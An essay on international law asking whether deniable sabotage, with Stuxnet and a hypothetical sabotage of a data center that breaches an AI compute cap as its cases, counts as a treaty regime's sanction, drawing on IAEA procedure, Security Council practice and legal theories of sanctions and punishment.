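# Can sabotage that no state admits count as a treaty regime's sanction?

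## How treaty regimes enforce their rules, and where secret sabotage comes in

A treaty regime is a treaty together with the bodies and procedures that interpret it, check whether members comply, and respond when they don't. Some regimes have little more than a text and a yearly conference. The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons also has a permanent staff of inspectors, a board that judges their findings, and a route to the United Nations Security Council, which can order every UN member to cut off trade with an offender. In the usual picture, enforcement follows that route. Inspectors report a breach, a collective body confirms it, and a sanction follows. For now, a sanction means a harm done in response to the breach of a rule.

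DeFrancia, in *Enforcing the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, lists industrial sabotage and cyber attacks alongside economic sanctions and military strikes as means that states have used to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. He adds that legal instruments do not clearly define the norms for enforcing nonproliferation duties. No collective body votes on a secret act of sabotage, and usually nobody admits it afterwards. But the target may be a state that has broken the rules, and the sabotage may damage the machines it used to break them. Such an act can therefore look like enforcement of the treaty. Most of the evidence on whether that description is accurate comes from the nuclear case.

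### From inspection to the Security Council

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept "safeguards", under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits, monitors and inspects their nuclear material. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency, based on a 1972 model.

Article XII.C of the agency's Statute sets out the next steps. As Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards*, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct at once any noncompliance that the Board "finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

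Paragraph 19 of the model agreement allows the Board to report a state to the Council without proof of a bomb. It is enough that the agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone to weapons, so a state can be reported simply for keeping inspectors from checking. In a June 2025 resolution, which the BBC saw and the Saudi Gazette quoted, the Board stated that the agency could not rule this out for Iran. According to Carlson, the Board needs stronger evidence to find that a state has actually diverted material. The evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the Board must first seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers.

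The IAEA's own penalties are light. DeFrancia lists special inspections, denial of assistance and suspension of membership. Harsher penalties are up to the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can require all UN members to cut economic or diplomatic ties with a state, and if it judges such measures inadequate, it can authorize force.

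The enforcement chain worked more or less as designed at least once, in the case of Iran. According to RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution*, the Board voted 27 to 3 on 4 February 2006 to report Iran to the Council. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and when Iran did not, it imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The banned activities included uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Reactors run on lightly enriched uranium and weapons need uranium enriched to roughly 90 percent, so the same plant can serve both. The sanctions stayed in force until the 2015 nuclear deal suspended them.

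### Where the chain stalls

Findlay (2016) writes in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that reports of noncompliance should in theory go automatically from inspectors to the UN Security Council, because the IAEA Statute uses "shall" at every step. But Findlay reviews eight cases since 1991 and finds that none followed this path. The IAEA Board may decline to pass a resolution on a report of noncompliance, or keep a clear case from the Council. It sent two cases, Romania and Libya, "for information purposes only", and the Council accordingly took no action.

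Some of this hesitation comes from the evidence, which is seldom overwhelming. Governors represent states with their own alliances, and a governor who doubts the data, or has political reasons to doubt them, can always ask for another round of inspections. The model agreement also requires the Board to give the accused state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The IAEA's members have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. In 2003 the Bush administration pressed the agency to use that word about Iran because doing so was supposed to trigger a referral. France, Germany and Britain were trying to negotiate with Tehran and preferred that the agency wait. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, asked his lawyers, who concluded that he could decide whether and when to use the term, and he wrote of "breaches" instead.

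This process takes time. Allegations about undeclared Iranian facilities came out in 2002, and the Board made its formal finding of noncompliance in September 2005. According to the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006), the Board put off the report to the Council that month and again in November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. China and Russia agreed to a referral in January 2006 on the condition, as Security Council Report (2006) noted, that the Council wait for a further report from ElBaradei in March before acting. The first UN sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the allegations.

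China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can also each veto enforcement action by the UN Security Council. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board again found Iran in noncompliance, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had spent years investigating. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Referring Iran to the Council required another resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, with 23 votes in favour, 3 against and 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action by the Council unlikely for that reason.

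Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a United States draft resolution to extend the work of the experts who track breaches of the sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*. The Council's members also disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany hold that a clause in the 2015 deal brought the old sanctions back in 2025, while Russia and China hold that the Europeans had no right to use the clause and that the sanctions remain terminated.

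The facts have meanwhile become harder to establish. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran's foreign ministry denies any noncompliance and says the attacks created the circumstances that others describe as violations (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). When the Board met again later in November, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

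A regime that gives the accused time to answer and needs broad agreement before it punishes will be slow almost by design, so none of this is quite a breakdown. The states that wrote the UN Charter included the veto on purpose. But a government that believes its rival is a year from a bomb may not want to wait four years. The air strikes of 2025 were one way to act sooner, and everyone knew who had carried them out. Sabotage is another way, and the state responsible never has to admit to it.

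### Sabotage and the degrees of secrecy

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disrupting a facility, machine or program by physical or cyber means. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define it more narrowly as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction is their word for the ordinary troubles of any organisation, such as faulty equipment and quarrels among colleagues, which a saboteur tries to worsen. Their definition does not include secrecy. Some campaigns are meant to be invisible, while others are conspicuous, like the explosion of thousands of Hezbollah members' pagers in September 2024.

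Deniability is therefore a separate matter. A deniable operation is one whose sponsor does not admit it and has arranged matters so that it can deny it, whether or not others suspect the sponsor. That covers some very different situations, depending on how much everybody else knows:

- **Nobody notices the operation.** Machines break, and their owner blames the supplier or the staff. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, call such an operation clandestine, because both the act and its author stay hidden. In a covert operation, in the sense they take from American law, it is the sponsor's role that stays out of sight.
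- **The target notices, but cannot attribute it.** The owner knows that somebody wrecked the plant on purpose and has several suspects, or none.
- **Nearly everyone attributes it to the same state, which never admits it.** Newspapers describe the operation in detail, foreign officials take the authorship for granted, and the government in question declines to comment.

These differences matter for any claim that sabotage enforces a rule. An engineer who thinks he bought bad bearings won't think anyone is punishing his country for breaching a treaty. His government may think so once it has a suspect, but it will have to guess at the reason. A sponsor can also end up with a different degree of secrecy than it intended, because a software bug or a talkative official can change what the world knows.

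### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the standard case, went through all of these stages. It was a computer virus that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Vićić and colleagues date the first signs of trouble to around 2008, when scientists there began to see more centrifuges fail than expected.

It is uncertain how many more centrifuges failed than usual. By some estimates, up to 10 percent might fail in normal operation, and the actual rate at Natanz was perhaps more than 20 percent. Vićić and colleagues take both figures from the journalist Kim Zetter, and both are hedged, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the damage. The plant's managers shut down large blocks of centrifuges for a time, and scientists lost their jobs. Yet Vićić and colleagues also call the virus's overall physical impact on Iran's progress "arguably fairly limited",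 citing a 2013 study by the political scientist Jon Lindsay. The two assessments can both be right, since a plant can lose many machines and still keep its program roughly on course. But an argument that Stuxnet enforced the treaty by setting Iran back should not overstate the delay.

The virus's makers wanted the failures to look like incompetence. A participant told the journalist David Sanger that the aim was to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid", and this seems to have worked for about two years. Then a coding error let the virus spread to computers outside Iran, and security experts in Belarus found it in 2010. The makers had programmed it to delete itself in 2012, so without the error the Iranians might still be blaming their suppliers.

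Vićić and colleagues treat it as settled that the United States and Israel were behind the operation. This attribution rests on press reporting, above all Sanger's 2012 account. The operation went unnoticed until 2010, and its author was not publicly known at first. It has been widely attributed to the two states since 2012, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet is a useful case because the regime had already acted against Iran by then. The Board had found Iran in noncompliance in 2005. The Council had banned enrichment and imposed sanctions, beginning with resolution 1737 of December 2006, and its orders bound Iran, although Findlay notes that Tehran had indicated from the outset that it would never accept them. The centrifuges at Natanz were therefore doing what the Council had forbidden. But the Council had responded with restrictions on trade and finance, and no resolution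 required or authorized any state to break Iranian machines. These facts are consistent with describing Stuxnet either as help for a collective decision that Iran was defying or as a private act by two states that happened to want the same thing as the Council.

### The case of State B

People tend to judge Stuxnet by their views on the history behind it, including decades of hostility between its target and the states reported to have built it, so an invented case is easier to analyze. The one used here concerns advanced AI. States have no such treaty in that field, but some proposals for one include cyber sabotage as a means of enforcement.

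Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train a single AI model. (Training builds a model's abilities from data, and for the largest models it occupies big data centers for months.) The members declare their data centers to an inspection agency that works much like the IAEA. A council of member states receives the agency's reports and can order trade restrictions against a member that breaks the cap, unless one of a few leading members vetoes them.

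State B belongs to the agreement. The inspectors report that B is carrying out an undeclared training run, well above the cap, in one of its data centers. B disputes the finding. The council meets twice, and both times an ally of B vetoes the restrictions. Some weeks later the data center is wrecked, which ends the training run. B's engineers are sure that the damage was deliberate, but they cannot show who caused it. No state claims the act, and the council makes no statement about it.

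Many people in the other member states would feel that the agreement had worked after all, because B was apparently cheating and then suffered harm. But no decision links the harm to the reported breach, and B has no one to ask whether the two are connected. For all B knows, the saboteur was a commercial rival, or an enemy who would have done the same if B had kept every rule.

Was the wrecking of the data center the regime's sanction, or only something bad that happened to a state that had broken the regime's rules? And how does it affect the way B and the other signatories see the regime's authority, meaning its standing to decide what members must do and what follows a breach?

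## What makes a harm a sanction

If a sanction is any harm done in response to the breach of a rule, then the wrecking of State B's data center was a sanction, provided that the saboteur was reacting to the breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* uses the word more loosely still. It describes economic sanctions as the politically motivated withdrawal of customary trade or finance, which a government could inflict on a country that had broken no rule. Most legal and philosophical definitions are stricter. Some depend on who does the harm, and others on what that party says publicly about it.

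### Kelsen: one state acting for the community

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) made sanctions part of his definition of law. Pellet and Miron (2013), in *Sanctions*, quote his 1951 statement that law is "by its very nature, a coercive order", which prescribes behaviour by attaching coercive measures to its opposite. For Kelsen, a sanction is an evil that the legal order attaches to a breach and that somebody inflicts on the offender against his will, by force if necessary.

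International law was an awkward case for this theory, since it had no police and, for much of Kelsen's career, nothing like the Security Council. Kelsen compared it to the law of societies without a central government, where a murdered man's family may lawfully kill the murderer. The avenger has his own reasons, but the legal order entitles him to act, so Kelsen counted him as an organ of the community, much as a hangman is. For Kelsen, a state that answers a breach with a reprisal, under the conditions international law sets, likewise carries out a sanction for the whole legal community, even if it alone decided to act.

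This let Kelsen reconcile self-help with his view that law must "establish a community monopoly of force", a 1944 phrase that Mitchell (2019) uses as an epigraph in *International Law as a Coercive Order*. Kelsen called law that relies on self-help primitive, because each state judges its own case, and he campaigned for an international court that states could not refuse. Mitchell argues that Kelsen extensively reworked his theory during and after the Second World War with institutional change in mind. The UN Charter has since banned most of the forcible reprisals that Kelsen first had in mind, so a state acting alone has fewer such sanctions available.

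Whether a harm is a sanction depends on whether the law empowers the state to do that kind of harm in response to that kind of breach, not on what the state believes it is doing. In his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen imagines a secret society that condemns a man as a traitor and sends a member to kill him. The members call it an execution, and an onlooker might see no difference, but in law it is murder because no legal norm empowered them. A state that believes it is enforcing a treaty could be in the same position. Kelsen's definition does not, however, require the state to tell anyone what it has done.

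### A decision by a competent body

Pellet and Miron prefer the definition by the Egyptian international lawyer Georges Abi-Saab, who describes sanctions as "coercive measures taken in execution of a decision of a competent social organ", meaning a body that the law empowers to act in the name of the whole community. The body must establish that a breach took place and order or recommend what follows. Abi-Saab wanted a "finding" because an injured state can offer only an "allegation" based on its own reading of the facts, which is enough for Kelsen's avenger to act on.

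The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, moved the same way. An early draft of its rules on state responsibility had an article called "Legitimate Application of a Sanction". The corresponding article in the final version of 2001 is about countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits to press another to stop or repair a breach, and they must meet set conditions and never involve force. The commission explained that it was following a trend in international law to reserve the word "sanction" for measures that an international organization decides on after a breach with serious consequences for the whole international community.

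According to Pellet and Miron, the dominant usage of "sanction" until the 1990s also covered measures an injured state took on its own. They trace the shift to the institutional definition partly to the Security Council, which began imposing sanctions regularly after 1990. Before then, it had imposed mandatory economic sanctions only on Southern Rhodesia and, in the form of an arms embargo, on South Africa. A glossary by the International Committee of the Red Cross still gives the older sense, in which one state can impose a sanction on another to make it comply.

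Pellet (2017) later loosened the definition, holding that a state can impose a sanction without having suffered from the breach, because it acts "in the name of the international community". That seems to let a single state impose a sanction. It also seems to require more than good intentions, since a burglar who robs a tax evader does not act in the name of the treasury, even if he despises tax evasion.

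### A penalty that somebody declares

The political scientist Margaret Doxey defined international sanctions in 1987 as penalties that follow as a "declared consequence" of the target's failure to observe international standards or obligations. Under this definition, any number of states can impose a sanction, but they have to tell the target that they are penalizing it for that failure.

Building on Doxey, Nossal argues in *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989) that sanctions differ from other ways of hurting a country because states impose them for wrongdoing and intend them as punishment. He goes back to the Latin *sanctio*, the penalty laid down for breaking a law and especially for violating something sacred. Punishment in this sense does concrete harm and publicly expresses the community's disapproval.

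Philosophers of criminal law had reached a similar view by arguing over a definition that H. L. A. Hart helped to make standard. For Hart, punishment must be unpleasant and must be for an offence against legal rules. It must fall on an actual or supposed offender, and someone else must inflict it deliberately. The punisher must also be an authority of the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

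Joel Feinberg objected in 1965 that this describes a parking ticket as well as a prison sentence. As Primoratz (1989) reports the objection in *Punishment as Language*, the description leaves out the symbolic significance of punishment. Feinberg held that punishing is a conventional way for an authority to express resentment and disapproval, either its own or that of those "in whose name" it punishes. In one of his examples, a pilot from one country fires on another country's plane over international waters, and the injured government demands that his superiors punish him. They would disavow the act by punishing him, but not if he merely had a car accident the following month. Feinberg also thought that punishment could vindicate a law by removing the doubt that grows when officials let breaches pass.

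Thomas Hobbes defined punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone it judges to have broken the law, and called everything else an act of hostility. Nossal recognizes that by this definition sovereign states never punish each other, so he drops the requirement of authority and adopts a formula from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, "an evil suffered that is inflicted for an evil committed".

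The Grotian formula does not require public expression either, so a secret saboteur could satisfy it. Nossal does not discuss that possibility, but a footnote suggests how he would have judged it. He argues that the sanctions the United States announced after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan were very probably punishment. The weapons it later funnelled to the Afghan rebels did Moscow far more harm, yet he writes that this help "was not, properly speaking, a punishment". He gives no reason. The aid began as a covert program, so his emphasis on public disapproval could explain the distinction, but he may only have meant that the aid's purpose was to win a war.

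### The four conditions

Taken together, these definitions yield four conditions that a harm might have to meet before it counts as a regime's sanction:

1. The harm answers a breach.
2. It is the collective's act.
3. Somebody communicates it as a response to the breach.
4. It stays within limits that someone can review.

No author in this group requires all four in so many words.

| Definition | Answers a breach | Collective's act | Communicated | Reviewable limits |
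|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelsen | Yes | Yes, but one state may act as the community's organ | No | Legal limits, without a reviewer |
| Abi-Saab and the ILC | Yes | Yes, through a competent body's decision | Not stated | Implied by competence |
| Doxey | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hart | Yes | Yes, through an authority of the legal system | No | Implied by authority |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes, as for Hart | Yes | Not stated |
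| Nossal | Yes, a moral wrong | No | Yes | No |

The condition that a sanction must have reviewable limits has the weakest support. The argument for it is that a body's competence has limits, so somebody must be able to tell when the body has exceeded them. Pellet and Miron add that a sanction meant to restore legality must be reversible, because the target is entitled to relief once it complies. Since 2009 an Ombudsperson has examined people's requests to be removed from the UN's Al Qaeda sanctions list, and European courts have struck down measures implementing the Security Council's listings. But for most of the Council's history hardly anyone could review its actions, and few lawyers would deny that its embargo on Rhodesia was a sanction. It is more plausible to require only a known standard for when the harm has gone too far or lasted too long, and somebody other than the punisher whom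 the target can ask to apply it.

The list omits Nossal's punitive intent because requiring it could exclude the least disputed sanctions, those imposed by the Council. UN bodies insist that the Council's measures are preventive rather than punitive.

### Five cases

The trade and financial restrictions that the Security Council imposed on Iran in 2006 meet the four conditions about as well as any measure does. Kelsen pointed out, however, that the Council acts to maintain or restore peace, "which is not necessarily identical with the law". Pellet and Miron answer that most threats to the peace come from a breach of law, and that by finding a threat the Council also creates a duty to end it. Iran had breached at least the Council's own earlier order to stop enriching uranium.

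The size of a harm does not show whether it is a sanction. Wrecking a centrifuge hall does vastly more damage than suspending a state's technical help from the IAEA. The agency's Statute lets the Board of Governors suspend that help when a state fails to correct its noncompliance, and the state may lose little more than some equipment and a training course. A strict reader of Abi-Saab might doubt that withdrawing a favour is coercive. Still, a competent body has made a finding, announced a consequence and kept the power to lift it.

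Definitions of a sanction differ on whether one state's trade cut-off counts. When President Carter restricted trade with the Soviet Union in January 1980, he said publicly that Moscow had to face consequences for invading Afghanistan. Doxey and Nossal would call that a sanction. Pellet and Miron would call it a countermeasure or, if the United States was free to stop the trade anyway, retorsion, which means an unfriendly but lawful act. Pellet and Miron classify the European Union's "autonomous sanctions" against Syria the same way, because the EU had no mandate from the wider community to establish a breach by a state outside its membership or to enforce the law against it. Newspapers will go on calling such measures sanctions, so this institutional definition departs from ordinary usage.

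Suppose next that a rival wrecks State B's data center to win a commercial race, without having heard of the inspectors' report. The rival harms a violator, but not because of the violation. This isn't a sanction by Nossal's remark that people punish "for something", or by nearly every other definition here. Cases with mixed motives are harder to classify, since a hostile neighbour may want the treaty enforced and also want B to be weak. One test is whether the neighbour would have called off the operation if B had shut down the training run first, but when the operation is deniable, only the saboteur can answer that.

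In the last hypothetical case, bad wiring burns the data center down. Newspapers blame the neighbour, the neighbour declines to comment, and B's cabinet and the regime's other members all believe that B has been punished for cheating. B's leaders might give up the training run. Nobody has done anything to B, so the fire is not a sanction under any of the definitions, but it has much the same effect as one. A harm can therefore frighten a violator into compliance without being a sanction.

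### Two centrifuge halls

Sabotage can look exactly like an accident to the state that suffers it. Suppose a state enriching uranium in breach of its treaty has two identical centrifuge halls. In the north hall, a batch of faulty bearings destroys 500 machines. In the south hall, a foreign agency uses computer code to destroy 500 machines because the state broke the treaty, and the code leaves traces that look exactly like faulty bearings. Each failure sets the program back six months. The engineers replace the bearings in both halls and never learn that the causes differed. The situation at Natanz was fairly close to this in Stuxnet's first two years.

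The sabotage in the south hall causes no more delay than the accident in the north hall, since both halls lose the same six months. It does not deter either, because the engineers will buy better bearings and their government has learned nothing about the consequences of cheating. But the sabotage depended on the breach, whether or not anyone knows it. If the state had kept the treaty, the machines in the south hall would still be spinning, while those in the north hall would have failed anyway. This dependence is part of what we mean by a sanction, though a government can take it into account only if it has some idea that it exists.

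Someone who believes in retribution may reply that the sabotage adds justice. Nossal observes that retributive punishment always "works", because its aim is met as soon as the offender suffers. On this view, what happened to the south hall was deserved and what happened to the north hall was bad luck, whether or not anyone finds out. This position is coherent and could fit Kelsen's definition if the law empowered the agency to act. But it is a strange position to hold on a regime's behalf, because the other members have no more reason than before to think that breaking the treaty has consequences, and the doubt that Feinberg wanted punishment to remove remains.

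Whether the sabotage can at least express condemnation depends on what expression is. Skillen (1980), in *How to Say Things with Walls*, complained early on that Feinberg's word "expression" covers several things that need separating. Chau (2016), in *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, separates communicative, motivational and symbolic expression. An act can express anger because anger moved the agent, as when a man alone in his kitchen throws a plate. In this motivational sense, the code in the south hall may well express disapproval of the breach. But it doesn't communicate disapproval, because its makers designed the damage to look like the result of bad bearings. Symbolic expression doesn't require that a message get through, but the act must recognizably stand for condemnation, and a worn bearing doesn't. Chau also sees difficulties in grounding punishment on motivational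 expression, and the south hall illustrates why, since the disapproval stays entirely inside the agency.

If the treaty's council instead votes for the sabotage in a closed session, the sabotage arguably meets Abi-Saab's institutional definition, since a competent body has made a finding and decided on a coercive measure, and he does not explicitly require it to publish either. It does not meet Doxey's declaratory definition, because nobody has declared anything to the target. Both definitions therefore exclude ordinary deniable sabotage by one state, Abi-Saab's because no competent body decided on it and Doxey's because the state does not admit it.

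### Choosing a definition

Most of the definitions exclude deniable sabotage, but Hart warned against ending the argument there, a move he called the "definitional stop". He had in mind philosophers who, when asked why the state shouldn't punish innocent people if that would prevent crime, replied that it wouldn't be "punishment". He preferred to admit odd cases as "sub-standard or secondary". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* illustrates this category with the punishment of people whom nobody even supposes to be offenders. Hart's own list also included decentralized sanctions, where someone other than an official punishes the breach of a legal rule. A defender of sabotage could accept the label "sub-standard" and ask why a regime with a paralysed council should reject such enforcement when it can get no other kind.

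The dispute is therefore partly about which definition should be used, and for what purpose. Kelsen's was made for a world with weak institutions, and it can still be applied when a veto blocks the council. However, it lets both parties to a quarrel claim to be the community's organ, each on the basis of its own allegation. The institutional definition avoids that problem but doesn't apply in the cases where people most want a breach answered. Under Doxey's, the target gets what it needs to change course, but any state that publicly states a grievance can appoint itself enforcer.

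The collective and communicated elements seem to matter most for judging a regime's authority, because members can hardly credit the regime with a harm that they cannot connect to it. That is a reason to prefer definitions with those elements in this inquiry, but it doesn't refute Kelsen. On his account, the wrecking of B's data center may still have been a sanction if the treaty or general international law empowered the saboteur to act for the other members.

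## When one state's act counts as the act of all

When a bailiff tows away a debtor's car, people say that the court took it. Kelsen thought that a state could act for other states in the same way, provided that the law empowered it to do so. Lawyers have since argued about how a state might acquire that power. The collective body could grant it in advance, explicitly or implicitly, approve the act afterwards, or let it pass in silence. Some lawyers also hold that when a state breaks a duty it owes to every member, any member may respond. Almost all the cases they argue over involve bombing campaigns and troop deployments that governments openly defended, so it isn't clear that the arguments apply to an act that nobody admits.

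### A mandate given in advance

The drafters of the UN Charter expected members to put troops at the Security Council's disposal. The Institut de Droit International (2009) describes a scheme in which the Council had final control over the use of force, and members acting without it could rely only on self-defence. The members never supplied the troops. Stahn (2003) explains in *Enforcement of the Collective Will After Iraq* that the Council instead authorized coalitions of willing states, first in Korea in 1950 and then regularly from 1990. Its usual formula permits "all necessary means" toward a stated goal. The Council used those words in November 1990 to authorize the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 1994 to authorize France to protect civilians in Rwanda.

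France sent its own soldiers, but the Security Council decided to permit the operation. White (2004) argues in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* that a decision taken under the Council's voting rules expresses a "corporate" will, which is more than the sum of what its members want. A state that voted against the operation, or had no seat on the Council, still belongs to the organization that permitted it.

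States can disagree about what even a plain mandate covers. Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *By passing the Security Council*, distinguish the goals for which the Council permits force from the methods a state uses to reach them. During the 1991 war, some governments complained that the coalition was bombing Iraq to destroy its industry, when the Council had only wanted Iraq out of Kuwait. Malaysia, which had voted for the mandate, worried that the coalition was treating it as a "blank cheque".

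A public mandate could probably cover an operation even if the state that carried it out stays hidden. The council in State B's agreement might publicly permit any member to disable the undeclared data center. If the center went dark three weeks later and no one claimed responsibility, the other members would still have good reason to connect the damage to the council's decision, much as the public can attribute an execution by firing squad to the state without knowing who fired the fatal shot. They couldn't rule out an accident or a commercial rival, but the council could remove most of that doubt by confirming that someone had carried out its mandate. In the original case, however, B's ally had vetoed even trade restrictions, so it would be very unlikely to allow a mandate for sabotage.

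### Enforcing the Council's will without its mandate

Governments that cannot get a mandate from the Security Council sometimes argue that they already have one, because the Council has condemned a state's conduct and demanded that it stop. They argue that a state that forces the other to comply is only carrying out the Council's will. Nico Krisch named this practice in the title of his 1999 article, "Unilateral Enforcement of the Collective Will".

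The dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq is a clear example. The Security Council's cease-fire terms after the 1991 war, set out in Resolution 687, required Iraq to disarm under inspection. In early 1998 Iraq was obstructing the inspectors, and American officials threatened a large attack, claiming that the Council's resolutions already allowed it. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, argued that the ban on using force against Iraq came from the cease-fire, so a "material breach" of its terms would end the ban and restore the 1990 permission to use force. Russia, France and China disagreed. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated new access for the inspectors, and the Council unanimously endorsed his agreement in Resolution 1154. In December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq anyway, on the same legal grounds.

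Lobel and Ratner reject this reading because it takes control away from the Council. They think the Council must state its goals clearly when it permits force, and that others should read vague language narrowly. They compare the practice to the way American presidents have treated votes to fund the military as permission for wars Congress never approved. As a result, they write, Congress's role in starting wars has generally declined.

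Defenders of implied authority reply that diplomacy often depends on vagueness. Anthony D'Amato, an international lawyer whom Lobel and Ratner quote, thought the interplay of politics and acquiescence made any demand for "unambiguous authorization" unrealistic. In 1991, for instance, the Western allies relied on an ambiguous resolution to set up safe havens for Kurds in northern Iraq. Jane Stromseth, another lawyer whom Lobel and Ratner cite, notes that the ambiguity allowed China and others to go along with the operation without formally authorizing it. A regime that requires explicit wording may get fewer useful compromises.

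That is a real drawback, but the Kosovo crisis shows that loose readings have one too. In 1998 the Council passed three resolutions on Yugoslavia's repression of Kosovo's Albanians, found a threat to the peace and warned that it would consider "additional measures", but it never used the "all necessary means" formula. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 without a mandate. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos report in *The Kosovo Crisis* that France said the action's legitimacy came from the Council's authority, and that Belgium told the International Court of Justice that the resolutions gave the campaign an "unchallengeable basis". Britain claimed to be acting "in support of purposes laid down by the UN Security Council", though without its express authorization.

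Russia and China had said in Council meetings that the resolutions did not authorize force, and by their account they let the resolutions pass only for that reason. No other member contradicted them at the time. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos conclude that the Council cannot have meant to authorize the bombing by implication. The episode also suggests how implied authority could weaken a regime. A government that expects its allies' enemies to treat any finding of breach as permission to attack will try to block the finding. In State B's agreement, B's ally might then veto a statement that merely confirmed the inspectors' findings, which it would otherwise have tolerated.

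The same argument came up again before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Resolution 1441, the Council had given Iraq a last chance to comply and provided that the Council would "consider" any further breach. Britain's Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, inferred that the Council had to discuss the matter, but not decide anything, before states used force. Stahn finds this unconvincing because the lack of a requirement for a second decision does not give any state a positive right to attack. He adds that the Council had reserved further enforcement to itself in Resolution 687, and that the 1990 permission referred only to resolutions that existed at the time.

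NATO's nineteen members could no more act as the Security Council than a single state could. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos hold that action without a mandate stays unilateral, or at most becomes "technically multilateral", however many states join in. Chesterman (2000), in *Just War or Just Peace?*, goes further and calls unilateral enforcement the opposite of collective action rather than a substitute for it. Wheeler (2003), in *Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention and International Law*, is more sympathetic to NATO. He starts from Hedley Bull's suggestion that intervention by some states need not threaten international order if it expresses "the collective will of the society of states", and asks whether a state without a UN mandate could show that its intervention does this.

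A state that wants its act to count as the act of all has to argue for it. Wheeler borrows a definition from W. Michael Reisman, in which a unilateral act pre-empts a decision that belonged to an official body, but the actor still claims that the act is lawful. In 1998, 1999 and 2003 the governments involved named the resolutions they relied on, and other governments could respond. Nobody has made such a claim for Stuxnet. A lawyer could construct one, since the Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but the states reported to have built the virus would still not have made it themselves.

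Authority granted in an explicit document doesn't have to be announced. A policeman with a valid warrant in his pocket acts lawfully even if he forgets to mention it. Implied authority, however, rests on a disputed reading of an ambiguous document, and states settle such readings, as far as they ever do, by asserting them and seeing who objects. If the saboteur asserts nothing, the other states have no reading to accept or reject.

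### Approval after the fact

A collective body can also approve an act after the fact. American officials relied on this idea during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba with the backing of the Organization of American States, a regional body. Under the UN Charter, regional bodies need the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the authorization could come later, and that the Council might give it merely by "taking note" of what the organization had done. According to scholarship that Lobel and Ratner cite, most states seem to have rejected that view.

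Liberia is a better case for approval after the fact. West African states sent troops into the Liberian civil war in 1990 through their regional organization, ECOWAS, without a mandate from the UN Security Council. In November 1992 the Council commended ECOWAS, in Resolution 788, for its efforts to restore peace. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos treat such a commendation as close to the minimum that could count as evidence of approval, and they acknowledge that other lawyers doubt it is enough.

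The Security Council never commended NATO for bombing Yugoslavia. A Russian draft resolution condemning the campaign failed by twelve votes to three, and some writers took the vote as approval. Pellet (2000), in *Brief Remarks on the Unilateral Use of Force*, disagrees, although he considers the intervention legitimate. He points out that if failing to condemn an act made it lawful, any permanent member could legalize a crime by vetoing the condemnation.

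Pellet thinks the Security Council changed the legal position on 10 June 1999, when it adopted Resolution 1244. The resolution welcomed Yugoslavia's acceptance of a peace plan and put Kosovo under UN administration, with an international force to keep order. Pellet admits that the resolution does not declare the bombing lawful, and that Russia and China still considered it illegal. But the Council endorsed the consequences of the bombing. If the bombing was unlawful, Pellet argues, it was aggression, and states have a duty not to recognize the results of aggression. He thinks it impossible that the Council would have endorsed such results. So in his view the resolution, together with the earlier arguments, made a good legal case for NATO. He calls this legalization after the event "unfortunate", because it leaves people unsure what the law is when they act.

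Franchini and Tzanakopoulos answer that the Council has to work with the facts it finds. When a war has ended and a province has no government, the Council must arrange for one, whoever started the war. They quote Bruno Simma, who wrote that the Council will often have to "accept or build upon" situations that involve illegalities. This seems the stronger view, because responding to the effects of an act doesn't mean approving of it. Pellet's argument would make it hard for the Council to deal with the aftermath of any unlawful war without endorsing the war.

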